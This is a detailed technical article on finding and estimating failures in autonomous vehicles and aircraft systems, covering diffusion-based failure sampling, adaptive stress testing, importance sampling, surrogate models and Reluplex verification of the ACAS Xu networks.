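$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{\mathbb{1}\{\rho(f(\mathbf{x})) \le 0\}\; p(\mathbf{x})}{P_{\text{fail}}}$$

The indicator in the numerator sets the probability of every safe run to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Dividing by the failure probability makes the total probability one. A thousand draws from this distribution would contain both kinds of collision in the right proportions. Running the disturbance model and keeping only the failures would produce correct draws, but it would waste nearly every run.

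A search can waste fewer runs by using the slope of the robustness. In *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference*, Delecki, Corso and Kochenderfer (2023) calculate how the outcome of a run changes with each disturbance and use that to move from one failure to the next, a technique called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. They first replace the sharp boundary between safe and failed runs with a smooth one, and they start many chains from different points so that the samples do not all end up in one place. On a crosswalk like Koren's, 78% of their samples were collisions, compared with 0.05% for plain Monte Carlo. In some of these collisions, the car had stopped completely and the pedestrian walked into it. The method only works if a program can differentiate the whole simulation, including the driving software, which rules out most commercial systems.

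### Diffusion-based failure sampling

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that needs no slopes. It uses a diffusion model, the type of neural network behind many image generators. During training, a program adds random noise to example sequences of disturbances in many small steps until only noise is left, and the network learns to undo each step. It can then turn pure noise into a new sequence. The network also takes a desired robustness as input, so engineers can request a sequence that leads to a near miss of half a metre or to a collision.

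There is no collection of failures to train on at the start, so diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) builds one as it goes:

1. Draw a batch of sequences from the disturbance model, run them all, and record the robustness of each run. Train the network on them.
2. Set a threshold at the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the batch, for example the lowest 30% of robustness values.
3. Draw desired robustness values at random between that threshold and failure, and let the network generate a sequence for each.
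4. Run the new sequences, record what robustness they really had, and add them to the collection.
5. Move the threshold to the worst fraction of the new batch, and retrain the network on the runs in the collection that fell below the previous threshold.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

For the crosswalk car, the worst 30% of the first 10,000 runs might come within 4 metres of the pedestrian without a collision. With retraining, that distance might fall to 2.5 metres and then 1 metre, until 30% of the batch collide and the loop stops. The network is unreliable where it has no training data, so the requests in step 3 cover the whole range down to failure, some close to the existing data and others beyond it. In a test on a simple problem, leaving out the desired robustness increased the number of rounds from four to eight.

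This loop does not guarantee that failures appear in the right proportions, so Delecki and colleagues checked them on five problems: a toy example with two numbers, a balancing pendulum (100 numbers), a car at an intersection (96), a lunar lander (400) and the automatic system that keeps an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground (1,200, from errors in six measurements over 200 time steps). For each problem, they collected 1,000 failures by plain Monte Carlo simulation as a reference. The lander fails about once in two million runs, so collecting its failures took two billion simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core.

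They then measured how close the generated failures were to the real ones (density) and what share of the real failures had a generated one nearby (coverage). The table gives the results for the two largest problems. The cross-entropy method, an older technique, repeatedly fits bell curves to the worst runs so far.

| Problem | Method | Density | Coverage | Share of samples that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
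| Lunar lander | DiFS | 0.65 | 0.88 | 67% |
| | Cross-entropy | – | – | 0% |
| | AST | 0.11 | 0.03 | 91% |
| F-16 | DiFS | 0.89 | 0.98 | 69% |
| | Cross-entropy | 0.74 | 0.34 | 42% |
| | AST | 0.16 | 0.002 | 41% |

On the lander, AST produced the most failures but covered only 3% of the real ones, which is mode collapse. Its 41% on the F-16 is an average over five attempts that varied so widely that some must have crashed the aircraft nearly every time and others hardly ever. An engineer who had made only one attempt, and rarely saw a crash, might have concluded that the system was safe.

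The DiFS results come from the method's own developers, and a follow-up by the same group was less favorable. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) extended the method to an intersection where the two cars can start at any position and speed. When the other car came from the same road as the car under test, 21% of the diffusion model's samples were collisions, while random (Monte Carlo) sampling had found 1,028 collisions in 707 million runs. For the other three roads, only 0.5% to 1.6% of the model's samples were collisions. In the worst of these cases, the model found collisions about six times as often as random sampling did, and the cross-entropy method did better than the model. Coverage fell to 0.43 for another road, so more than half of the real failures had no generated failure nearby.

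### The Torc truck test

All of these tests used simple driving software, mostly the Intelligent Driver Model, in which crashes may be easy to find. In July 2026, researchers from Stanford and Torc Robotics, the truck developer that helps fund the Center for AI Safety, reported a test on Torc's commercial planner, which chooses the truck's path. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) describe the test as the first use of either AST or DiFS on such a system.

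The planner generates many possible paths, selects one using a hierarchy of rules, then refines it for safety and comfort. It also has safety overrides. The researchers treated the whole planner as a black box inside a commercial simulator. In the test scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway, and the disturbance is an error in that vehicle's perceived position. Under random errors, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of runs. Torc's planner did not crash in any of its 2,000 runs, which took 26 hours to simulate. By the same calculation as for the 300 crossings, its failure probability in this scenario is below about 0.15% at 95% confidence.

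Both search methods then got 1,000 training runs, followed by 300 runs for evaluation.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision | Average log-probability of the noise | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo | 2,000 | 0% | – | – |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | −2,870 | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | −1,491 | $0.52 |

Both methods found collisions that random testing had missed, and they needed very little computation. The adversary trained with AST also worked when the cut-in was 5 metres closer or further away, causing a collision in all 100 runs each time.

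AST's collisions came from much less likely noise. The log-probabilities differ by about 1,380, which corresponds to a probability ratio with some 600 digits. Part of the gap may come from runs that lasted longer before the collision, since every further step changes the sum, but under this noise model AST's collisions look like events that would never occur by chance. This is odd, because AST is meant to find the most likely failure. It probably happened because the penalty for ending without a collision was large and the training was short, so the adversary learned to cause crashes but had little time to make them likelier. The log-probability was improving, since its average over the training runs was still −4,506. Warner and colleagues acknowledge that longer training would be preferable and say that their simulator limited it.

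DiFS was even shorter of runs, since Delecki and colleagues had allowed it 50,000 to 100,000 per problem. Its 3% is far below the 30% at which the full procedure would have stopped, so more rounds would probably have raised it. Its nine collisions seem more useful to an engineer than AST's 280 or so, because the noise that caused them was about as likely as the noise in ordinary random runs.

Warner and colleagues sorted the nine collisions by a standard traffic measure, the deceleration needed to avoid a crash. They classed four as unavoidable because the required deceleration exceeded 7 metres per second squared, the most the truck's brakes can deliver. They classed the other five as planner failures because the truck could have braked in time. On average, the required deceleration passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, so the planner may have made an earlier mistake even in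 the crashes classed as unavoidable. Ten further runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of colliding.

Getting AST to work also took some tuning, which the comparison leaves out. The researchers tried about 15 settings with 300 runs each. The default learning rate, which controls how strongly each batch of runs changes the network, led to collisions in 96% of runs. A rate about three times higher and one six times lower each led to collisions in 3% of runs. A search may therefore find no failures because it was badly set up, which is a good reason not to treat that result as evidence of safety.

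### The assumed noise

The position errors in this test did not come from measurements of Torc's sensors. Real sensor errors are skewed, expensive to characterise and different for every hardware configuration, so Warner and colleagues set the noise model as an upper limit instead. Errors follow a bell curve around zero, and their standard deviation grows with the distance to the other vehicle, $x$ along the road and $y$ across it:

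$$\sigma_x = 0.02\,x + 1 \qquad\qquad \sigma_y = 0.00625\,y + 0.2$$

At 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road is 2 metres. The limit works as a specification. If a sensor's errors stay within it, the truck should be at least as safe as it was in the simulation, so Torc could change its supplier without repeating the test.

This is a sensible approach without data, but the argument holds only if larger errors are always worse, and an error's duration also matters. Suppose a sensor's errors are independent between readings and have a standard deviation of 2 metres. Averaged over ten readings, they largely cancel, leaving a standard deviation of about 0.6 metres. If a better sensor has the same 1-metre error in all ten readings, its average error is still 1 metre. It meets the specification but may cause worse planning. Missed pedestrians also cluster across readings, as in the example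 of the five missed frames.

The detailed results are also limited to one manoeuvre with one other vehicle, and the only simulated error is in that vehicle's perceived position. Errors in its speed or heading, a vehicle the truck fails to detect, or a wet road might cause quite different failures. No one recreated the collisions with a real truck. The test shows that these searches can find failures in a commercial planner, which people had reason to doubt, but it does not estimate how often Torc's trucks would crash. Torc employees co-wrote the paper, so a test by an outside group would be welcome.

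### Sorting the failures

Engineers can learn little about what went wrong from hundreds of noise sequences. Warner and colleagues condensed the sequences from 300 AST failures with principal component analysis, which finds a few basic patterns whose weighted sums reproduce most of the variation in a large data set. They then grouped the resulting patterns by similarity and converted each group back into a typical noise sequence, which they call an eigenfailure.

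The errors across the road followed nearly the same pattern in every failure. The errors along the road varied more and fell into three groups. The first three patterns together explained only 40% of their variation. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, so engineers know which moments to examine. When the researchers fed the eigenfailures back into the simulator, the truck crashed in every scenario they tried.

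The method is promising, but this was an easy test for it. AST's failures already resembled each other, and its adversary had caused collisions in almost any version of the cut-in, so the typical sequences could be expected to cause them too. The eigenfailures also contain artifacts of the adversary. A collision required an error to the left, but AST first added an unnecessary error to the right. An engineer could waste days looking for the cause of that error in the truck's perception system. Analyzing DiFS failures would be more useful, but nine are too few for this analysis.

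### Giving the failures to the planner

Most engineers will use a failure they find to fix a specific defect, as with the car that ignored people at the kerb. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) goes further and puts the failure sampler inside the car.

Their diffusion model needs 1,000 denoising steps to generate a sample, which is too slow for driving, so they trained a second network to imitate it in a single step. As the car approaches an intersection, this network generates sensor errors that could cause a collision from the current positions and speeds. The planner simulates where the other car might go with each error, then chooses the accelerations that keep the greatest distance from it in the worst case. Close to the intersection, where the network has no training data, the planner reuses its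 last batch of samples and takes the most cautious action among those that still fit the sensor readings.

In simulation, this planner collided less often than the Intelligent Driver Model and got through the intersection in time more often. The second result matters because a car can always reduce its collisions by waiting. However, the comparison favored the planner, because the Intelligent Driver Model is an easy baseline to beat and the other car followed the same formula in the tests as in training.

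Wang and colleagues also had to train a separate network for each road from which the other car might arrive, because a single network had learned mostly from the road with the most collisions and overlooked the others. Even a method built to find every kind of failure can therefore focus on the most common kind. If engineers change the planner to avoid the sampled failures, the new planner has a different failure distribution, so they have to run the search again.

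## Estimating how often a system fails

To estimate a failure probability, engineers have to draw the disturbances at random or correct for how they chose them. The roughly 280 collisions that AST caused in the Torc test don't measure how often the truck would crash, because the adversary chose the sensor noise.

### Counting failures in random runs

Plain Monte Carlo estimation means drawing $n$ runs from the disturbance model and dividing the number of failures by $n$. When there are no failures, the result is a bound instead, as with the 300 crossings. A system with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent runs with probability $(1-p)^n$, and the 95% bound is the value of $p$ at which this falls to 5%:

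$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For Torc's 2,000 clean runs, this gives the 0.15% limit, which applies only to the simulated cut-in and its assumed sensor noise. The limit is consistent with the collisions the searches found there, since a probability below 0.15% can still be above zero.

One failure in the 2,000 runs would raise the limit to about $4.7/n$, or 0.24%. If the engineers then fixed the defect, they would have to restart the count.

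An actual estimate needs failures to count. Its standard error, relative to the true probability $P$, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P}{nP}}$$

Here $nP$ is the expected number of failures, so estimating the failure probability with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a failure probability of $10^{-r}$ requires $10^{r+2}$ runs. A probability of one in a million therefore requires 100 million runs. Torc's 2,000 runs took 26 hours, so 100 million would take almost 150 years at the same speed.

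### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws the disturbances from a different distribution $q$, the proposal, under which failures are common. It then gives each failure a weight to undo the distortion:

$$P = \int_{\text{fail}} p(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} = \int_{\text{fail}} \frac{p(\mathbf{x})}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,q(\mathbf{x})\,d\mathbf{x} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\mathbf{x}_i)\,\mathbb{1}\{\mathbf{x}_i \text{ fails}\}, \qquad w = \frac{p}{q}$$

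If the proposal makes some disturbance 1,000 times as likely as it really is, a failure with that disturbance counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average as long as $q$ is above zero wherever a failure is possible.

Suppose a car has two independent sensor errors, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The car fails when the first error is above 3 or below -3 and the second is above 3. The failure probability is $0.0027 \times 0.00135$, or about 3.6 in a million. Plain sampling needs about 27 million runs to estimate this probability with a 10% error.

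Failures lie in two separate regions, so a sensible proposal draws half its samples from a bell curve centred on (3, 3) and half from one centred on (−3, 3). About a quarter of the draws then fail. A failure exactly at (3, 3) has a weight of $2e^{-9}$, or about 0.00025, and failures further out in that region count for less. The variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\int_{\text{fail}} \frac{p(\mathbf{x})^2}{q(\mathbf{x})}\,d\mathbf{x} - P^2\right)$$

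In this example the integral is about 19 times $P^2$, so reducing the error to 10% takes about 1,800 runs. Plain sampling would take about 15,000 times as many.

Suppose the engineers don't know about the left-hand failures and use only the bell curve at (3, 3). A left-hand failure requires a first error six standard deviations from the centre of that curve, so one turns up about once in two billion draws. With 1,800 runs, the estimate will settle near 1.8 in a million, half the true value. The error estimated from the scatter of the weights will be only 10%, and repeating the exercise will give much the same answer.

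If a draw did land on (−3, 3), its weight would be about 8,100, and the estimated "probability" would jump to 4.5. By the variance formula, with just one centre missing, a true 10% error would take about 240 billion runs, or 9,000 times as many as plain sampling. Renganathan and Booth (2026) warn in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* that using a poor proposal can be worse than using none.

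A common precaution is to take some draws, say a tenth, from the original distribution. No weight can then exceed 10, which prevents large jumps in the estimate. But left-hand failures still occur only about once in 5.5 million draws, so an engineer with 1,800 runs will almost certainly miss them.

### Moving the proposal towards the failures

The ideal proposal is the failure distribution itself. Every draw from it is a failure with a weight of exactly $P$, so one run would give $P$. Nobody can write this distribution down without knowing $P$, but several methods approximate it in stages.

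The cross-entropy method starts with runs from the disturbance model and selects the worst, such as the 20% with the lowest robustness. It fits a bell curve, or a mixture of several, to their disturbances, draws new runs from it, and repeats until the selected runs are all failures. The weights correct both the fit and the final estimate for drawing runs from the fitted curve instead of the original disturbance model.

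The method typically goes wrong when its proposal has no centre near one of the ways the system fails. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, tested a version of the method on a controller that balances a pendulum against random pushes. The pendulum fails by tipping more than 45 degrees to the left or right, but the fitted proposal pushed in only one direction. The estimates averaged 54% below the true value and varied by only about 5 percentage points over ten attempts, so an engineer who had no reference value would have found their agreement reassuring.

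Adaptive multilevel splitting avoids fitting a curve. It breaks one small probability into a product of larger ones:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = P(\rho \le \rho_1)\; P(\rho \le \rho_2 \mid \rho \le \rho_1)\cdots P(\rho \le 0 \mid \rho \le \rho_{m-1})$$

For the crosswalk car, the closest 100 of 1,000 random runs might come within 4 metres of the pedestrian. The method copies those 100 and makes small random changes to their disturbances. It accepts or rejects each change so that the new runs follow the disturbance model's distribution, restricted to runs that come within 4 metres. The closest tenth of these might come within 2.5 metres, and the process repeats from there. If the sixth level is failure, and a tenth of the runs reach each level, the estimated failure probability is $0.1^6$, or one in a million.

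That takes about 6,000 runs. If the runs were independent, the error would be about 23%, and plain sampling would need more than 18 million runs to match it. But the runs descend from a few survivors and resemble each other, so the error is larger. Splitting is also prone to mode collapse. If all 100 survivors involve a pedestrian coming from the left, small changes to them may never produce one coming from the right. A pedestrian hidden behind a van is also difficult, because the runs may look safe until she steps out.

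### Proposals for long simulations

Real simulations have far more than two disturbances. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) studied an F-16's automatic ground-avoidance system with 202 random inputs. A single bell curve needs about 20,500 numbers to describe how all the inputs vary together. Each round of the paper's cross-entropy procedure had to fit eight such curves to the roughly 2,000 runs it selected.

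They therefore let each curve stretch in only eight directions, which the procedure learns from the runs, and gave it the same small spread in every other direction. On a simulated oscillator with 200 inputs and a failure probability near one in a thousand, the estimates were typically within about 3% of the reference value after 30,000 runs. Plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs for that accuracy, and ordinary bell curves gave estimates 99.9% too low.

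The F-16 was harder. It can fail by hitting the ground or by stalling as it pulls up, and the ordinary curves found only the stalls. The low-rank curves found both, but their estimates still averaged 49% too low and varied widely. They used about 69,000 runs. Plain sampling with that many runs would have had a standard error of about 15%, so the improved method was clearly worse than plain sampling on the most realistic test system. Kruse and colleagues also tried sequential importance sampling, a relative of splitting that moves a population of runs towards failure. It needed two to five times as many runs as the cross-entropy procedure, and on the F-16 its estimates were 64% too low.

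Delecki and colleagues instead make the proposal depend on the current state of the simulation. A neural network receives the state at each time step, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and returns a bell curve for the next disturbance. It can learn to push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right, which covers both kinds of fall with one rule. The weight of a whole run is the product of the ratios at each step:

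$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

To train the network, the algorithm keeps a set of runs and uses the current network to propose a replacement for each. It accepts replacements with a probability that depends on their weights, then adjusts the network to make the accepted runs more likely. A smooth version of the failure test allows the network to learn from near misses in the early rounds. The final estimate uses every run.

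The table shows the average size of the error over ten attempts, with 50,000 runs in each.

| | Pendulum | Crosswalk car | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 runs | 1.96 | 5.90 | 2.23 | 6.59 |
| Plain sampling | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

For the pendulum, plain sampling would need roughly 14 million runs to match the state-dependent proposal. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the reference value came from 10 million plain runs. Those would contain only about 196 pendulum failures, so the reference itself is uncertain by about 7%. Delecki and colleagues also claim at least a twofold reduction in variance over the other methods, but the aircraft column, with 18% against 26%, doesn't seem to support that claim.

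Because the weight is a product of ratios, errors in the ratios also compound. If the ratio is 5% too high at each of 200 steps, the weight ends up about 17,000 times too high. A single bell curve also fits badly when two very different disturbances would both lead to failure from the same state, such as when a pedestrian could either speed up or stop suddenly. The curve has to be wide enough to cover both, so it wastes draws on harmless disturbances between them.

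### Replacing the system with a surrogate

When each run takes a lot of computation, engineers can fit a faster statistical model to the results of a few runs and query that instead. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) does this with a Gaussian process, which predicts the outcome at an untested point from nearby tests and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The method only requires whether each run failed, not a robustness value.

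Each round adds three tests: one where the surrogate is most uncertain, one near the predicted boundary between safe and failed runs, and one inside a predicted failure region. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation, but for the first two this preference fades as the search proceeds, so they eventually cover unlikely conditions too.

Moss and colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for Xwing's autonomous cargo aircraft. A flight simulator generated an image of the runway for a given glide angle and distance, and they counted a failure when the network didn't detect the runway. They assumed that glide angles follow a bell curve around 3 degrees and that shorter distances matter more. They report better accuracy than existing methods with "orders of magnitude fewer samples", and said in 2023 that Xwing was using the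 results to supplement its certification work with the Federal Aviation Administration.

For a system that always gives the same result under the same conditions, Moss and colleagues calculate the final probability from the surrogate, which they evaluate on a grid of 500 by 500 points. This takes very little computation, but a small failure region that no test hit counts as safe, and evaluating the surrogate at more points won't correct that. The grid also quickly becomes impractical as inputs are added, growing from 250,000 points with two inputs to 62.5 billion with four. The runway estimate therefore covers only glide angle and distance, leaving out other conditions such as fog.

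Renganathan and Booth, at Penn State and Virginia Tech, use the surrogate mainly to choose where to sample, and they correct its predictions with weighted results from real runs. They also draw some points from the original distribution, reducing that share slowly enough that the search eventually reaches every region. In one test with two inputs, the five starting points missed three of the four failure regions, but the method had found all four after 45 runs. With a failure probability of about 9 in 100,000, the estimate settled after about 200 runs, whereas plain sampling would need about 1.1 million runs for a 10% error.

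They prove that the method won't miss a failure region, but only as the number of samples goes to infinity. Their tests, including a bending beam and a twisted shaft, had two to five inputs, while the crosswalk simulation in the table has 500. They acknowledge that both parts of the method scale poorly.

### Adversarial traffic at Michigan

Henry Liu's group at the University of Michigan applies importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. In a 2023 paper in Nature, Shuo Feng, Liu and colleagues trained hostile traffic with dense reinforcement learning, which removes uneventful moments from the training data so the neural network learns from the critical ones. In October 2026, the group posted a proposal for outside organisations to test driving software without access to its code. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and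 colleagues, 2026) describes two tests, one of basic skills and one that estimates a crash rate.

The crash-rate test, called the Driving Intelligence Test, requires simulated drivers who crash about as often as real ones. Recorded traffic contains too few crashes to ensure this, so the simulator makes each driver occasionally overlook one of the six nearest vehicles. Liu and colleagues adjust how often different human errors occur until the mix of crash types matches real records. The simulated drivers then crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash data.

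At each moment, the program considers every manoeuvre that the surrounding vehicles might make. It multiplies each manoeuvre's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would cause a crash with the car under test, then adds up the results for each vehicle. The program selects the vehicle with the highest total as the adversary and makes its dangerous manoeuvres more likely, while the other vehicles drive naturally. If a driver's natural probability of cutting in is 1 in 10,000 and the program raises it to 1 in 10, a crash after the cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the driver stays in lane, the program multiplies the run's weight by 1.11.

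The program estimates the chance of a crash from a model of a human driver because it has no access to the internals of the software under test. If that software crashes the car in situations that people handle easily, the program won't make those situations more frequent, and the test will find them hardly faster than plain sampling would.

The companion paper, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), applies both tests to Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. In the skills test, the software faced 14 kinds of situation at different levels of difficulty, with three runs of each case, and a single collision meant failing that skill. It passed six. It hit no pedestrians in the 50 crosswalk cases, but it collided in 79% of the cases where someone crossed elsewhere. It was also sometimes overcautious,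 overreacting to 81% of the vehicles that cut in.

A pass is supposed to show competence with 95% confidence, but that confidence depends on the assumption that a car which passes one case will also pass similar ones, so it differs in kind from the confidence in the $3/n$ bound. If the 50 crosswalk cases had been random draws, the absence of collisions would only put the failure probability below about 6%. Liu and colleagues chose the cases to cover hard situations more densely, which is a good way to find weaknesses but doesn't yield a failure rate.

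The crash rate estimate came from about 3,500 laps that Autoware drove in a simulated version of Mcity, the university's test town. It was 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The simulator gave the software the exact positions of other road users, so the estimate doesn't account for errors from cameras and other sensors. Autoware is also an easy case for the method because it crashes so often. It would have 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving, while a car as safe as the average human driver would take 33 million miles. The method is meant for cars that safe, and the Autoware result doesn't show how well it works on them.

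The laps exposed specific defects. In one roundabout, Autoware got stuck after replanning its path around an encroaching vehicle, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position. The developers fixed this after Liu and colleagues reported it. The software also proceeded when it had the right of way even if other drivers clearly weren't going to stop, and it sometimes blocked a junction because it predicted that cross traffic would run a red light.

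Liu and colleagues then ran both tests on the real Mcity track. A Lincoln running Autoware drove among virtual vehicles and again crashed in several ways, including hitting a virtual car that ran a red light. A Tesla Model 3 with Full Self-Driving version 12.5.5 faced a dummy car turning left across its path and a dummy child crossing the road, in five cases each, and passed all ten. The researchers present the Tesla results as showing that outsiders can test a commercial car. The results are weak statistical evidence, because even if the ten cases had been drawn at random, passing them all would only show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below about 26%.

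## Proving properties of a neural network

Random runs, however many, leave untested inputs between them. For a neural network taken on its own, a program called a verifier can sometimes check all the inputs in a region at once. The engineers choose a region of inputs $X$ and a set of allowed outputs $Y$, and the verifier tries to prove that the network $f$ satisfies

$$f(x) \in Y \quad \text{for every } x \in X$$

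For the crosswalk car, $f$ might be a small network that turns distance and speed into a braking command. $X$ could be all inputs with a distance below 20 metres and a speed above 10 metres per second, and $Y$ could be all hard-braking commands. The verifier either proves the property, finds a counterexample (an input in $X$ whose output is outside $Y$), or runs out of time.

### Two units, worked by hand

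Most of this work concerns networks that use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. Everything else in such a network is multiplication by fixed weights and addition, which is easy to analyse. Fixing which ReLUs are active (passing their input through) and which are inactive would reduce the whole network to one linear function. But each ReLU doubles the number of cases, so a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ cases, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$.

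A network with two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 1$$

Suppose the requirement is that $y$ never exceeds 1.5.

Interval arithmetic passes the range of each quantity through the network. Both $x$ and $-x$ lie between −1 and 1, so each ReLU gives something between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. These bounds are correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The sum could equal 2 only if both ReLUs gave 1 for the same $x$, which is impossible. Interval arithmetic misses this because it doesn't track that both ReLUs depend on the same $x$.

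Splitting the problem into two cases proves the requirement. If $x$ is zero or more, the second ReLU gives zero and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is zero or less, the first ReLU gives zero and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1. The true maximum is therefore 1, which meets the requirement.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds, and complete if it always reaches an answer given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Case splitting is sound and complete, but the number of cases can become very large.

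Many fast verifiers use something in between, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines. For inputs from −1 to 1, $\text{ReLU}(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$. Adding the lines for the two units gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} + \frac{-x+1}{2} = 1$$

The $x$ cancels, so this proves the requirement without any split. In a deep network, however, the gaps between the ReLUs and their lines add up across layers, and the bound may become too loose to prove the requirement. The verifier can then split a few ReLUs and recompute the bounds for each case.

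No known method avoids the explosion in every case. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that the problem is NP-complete by showing how to turn any logic puzzle of a well-known hard type into a question about a ReLU network. Verification is therefore practical only if the networks people actually use are easier to verify than the worst ones.

### How Reluplex works

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. Its Stanford developers named it after "ReLU" and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for finding numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and limits. The simplex method starts with a guess and repeatedly adjusts any variable outside its limits.

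Reluplex uses one variable for each ReLU's input, $b$, and another for its output, $a$. The two-unit network becomes $b_1 = x$, $b_2 = -x$ and $y = a_1 + a_2$. The rule $a = \max(0, b)$ isn't linear, so the algorithm lets the guess break it temporarily and repairs the guess later.

Suppose we want to know whether $y$ can reach 0.5. All the variables start at zero, so $y$ is too low and the algorithm raises it to 0.5. The sum then requires $a_1 = 0.5$. The first ReLU is now inconsistent, because its input is 0 and its output is 0.5, so the algorithm raises $b_1$ to 0.5. This makes $x = 0.5$ and $b_2 = -0.5$. The second ReLU correctly gives zero, so the algorithm has found an input without splitting.

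When Reluplex checks whether $y$ can reach 1.5, every repair breaks another constraint. After repairing the same ReLU five times, Reluplex splits it into an active case and an inactive case. In the active case, $b_1 \ge 0$, so $x \ge 0$ and $b_2 \le 0$. The second ReLU must therefore be inactive, although Reluplex never split it. Working out new limits from old ones in this way is called bound tightening. With the second ReLU inactive, $y = x \le 1$, which contradicts $y \ge 1.5$. The inactive case leads to a contradiction in the same way, so no input can make $y$ reach 1.5.

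Bound tightening matters even more in larger networks. In experiments by Katz and colleagues, splitting about 10% of the ReLUs often settled all the others. Reluplex also traces each contradiction back to the split that caused it, so it can sometimes undo several later splits at once.

Reluplex was tested against five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with a limit of four hours per question. It answered all eight, each within 93 seconds. The best of the other solvers answered three, and two answered none.

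### The ACAS Xu networks

The main test was ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. Its advice came from a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Researchers had trained 45 neural networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. It has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories, and the system chooses the one with the lowest score. The advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary.

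Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests could not rule out a wrong advisory between the tested points. Katz and colleagues instead wrote ten properties. Property 3, for example, covers situations where an intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and flying towards the drone, with both aircraft moving at more than 950 feet per second. In all these situations, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

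| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 hours |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead, approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 8 hours |
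| 4. Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 hours |
| 5. Intruder near, approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 50 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after a weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
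| 9. Intruder nearby after a weak right: strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 hours |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved | 5.5 hours |

The times are totals over the networks that gave an answer, and they add up to about ten days.

The counterexample to property 8 revealed a real defect, because the network's output did not match the table it was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

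Property 2 is less clear. Katz and colleagues decided that the 35 violations were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. That explains why "clear of conflict" might not come first, but it doesn't obviously explain why it comes last. Perhaps the property was badly chosen, as writing the right requirement is hard here too. But an outside reviewer would want to see the engineers' argument for dropping a requirement after the system had failed it.

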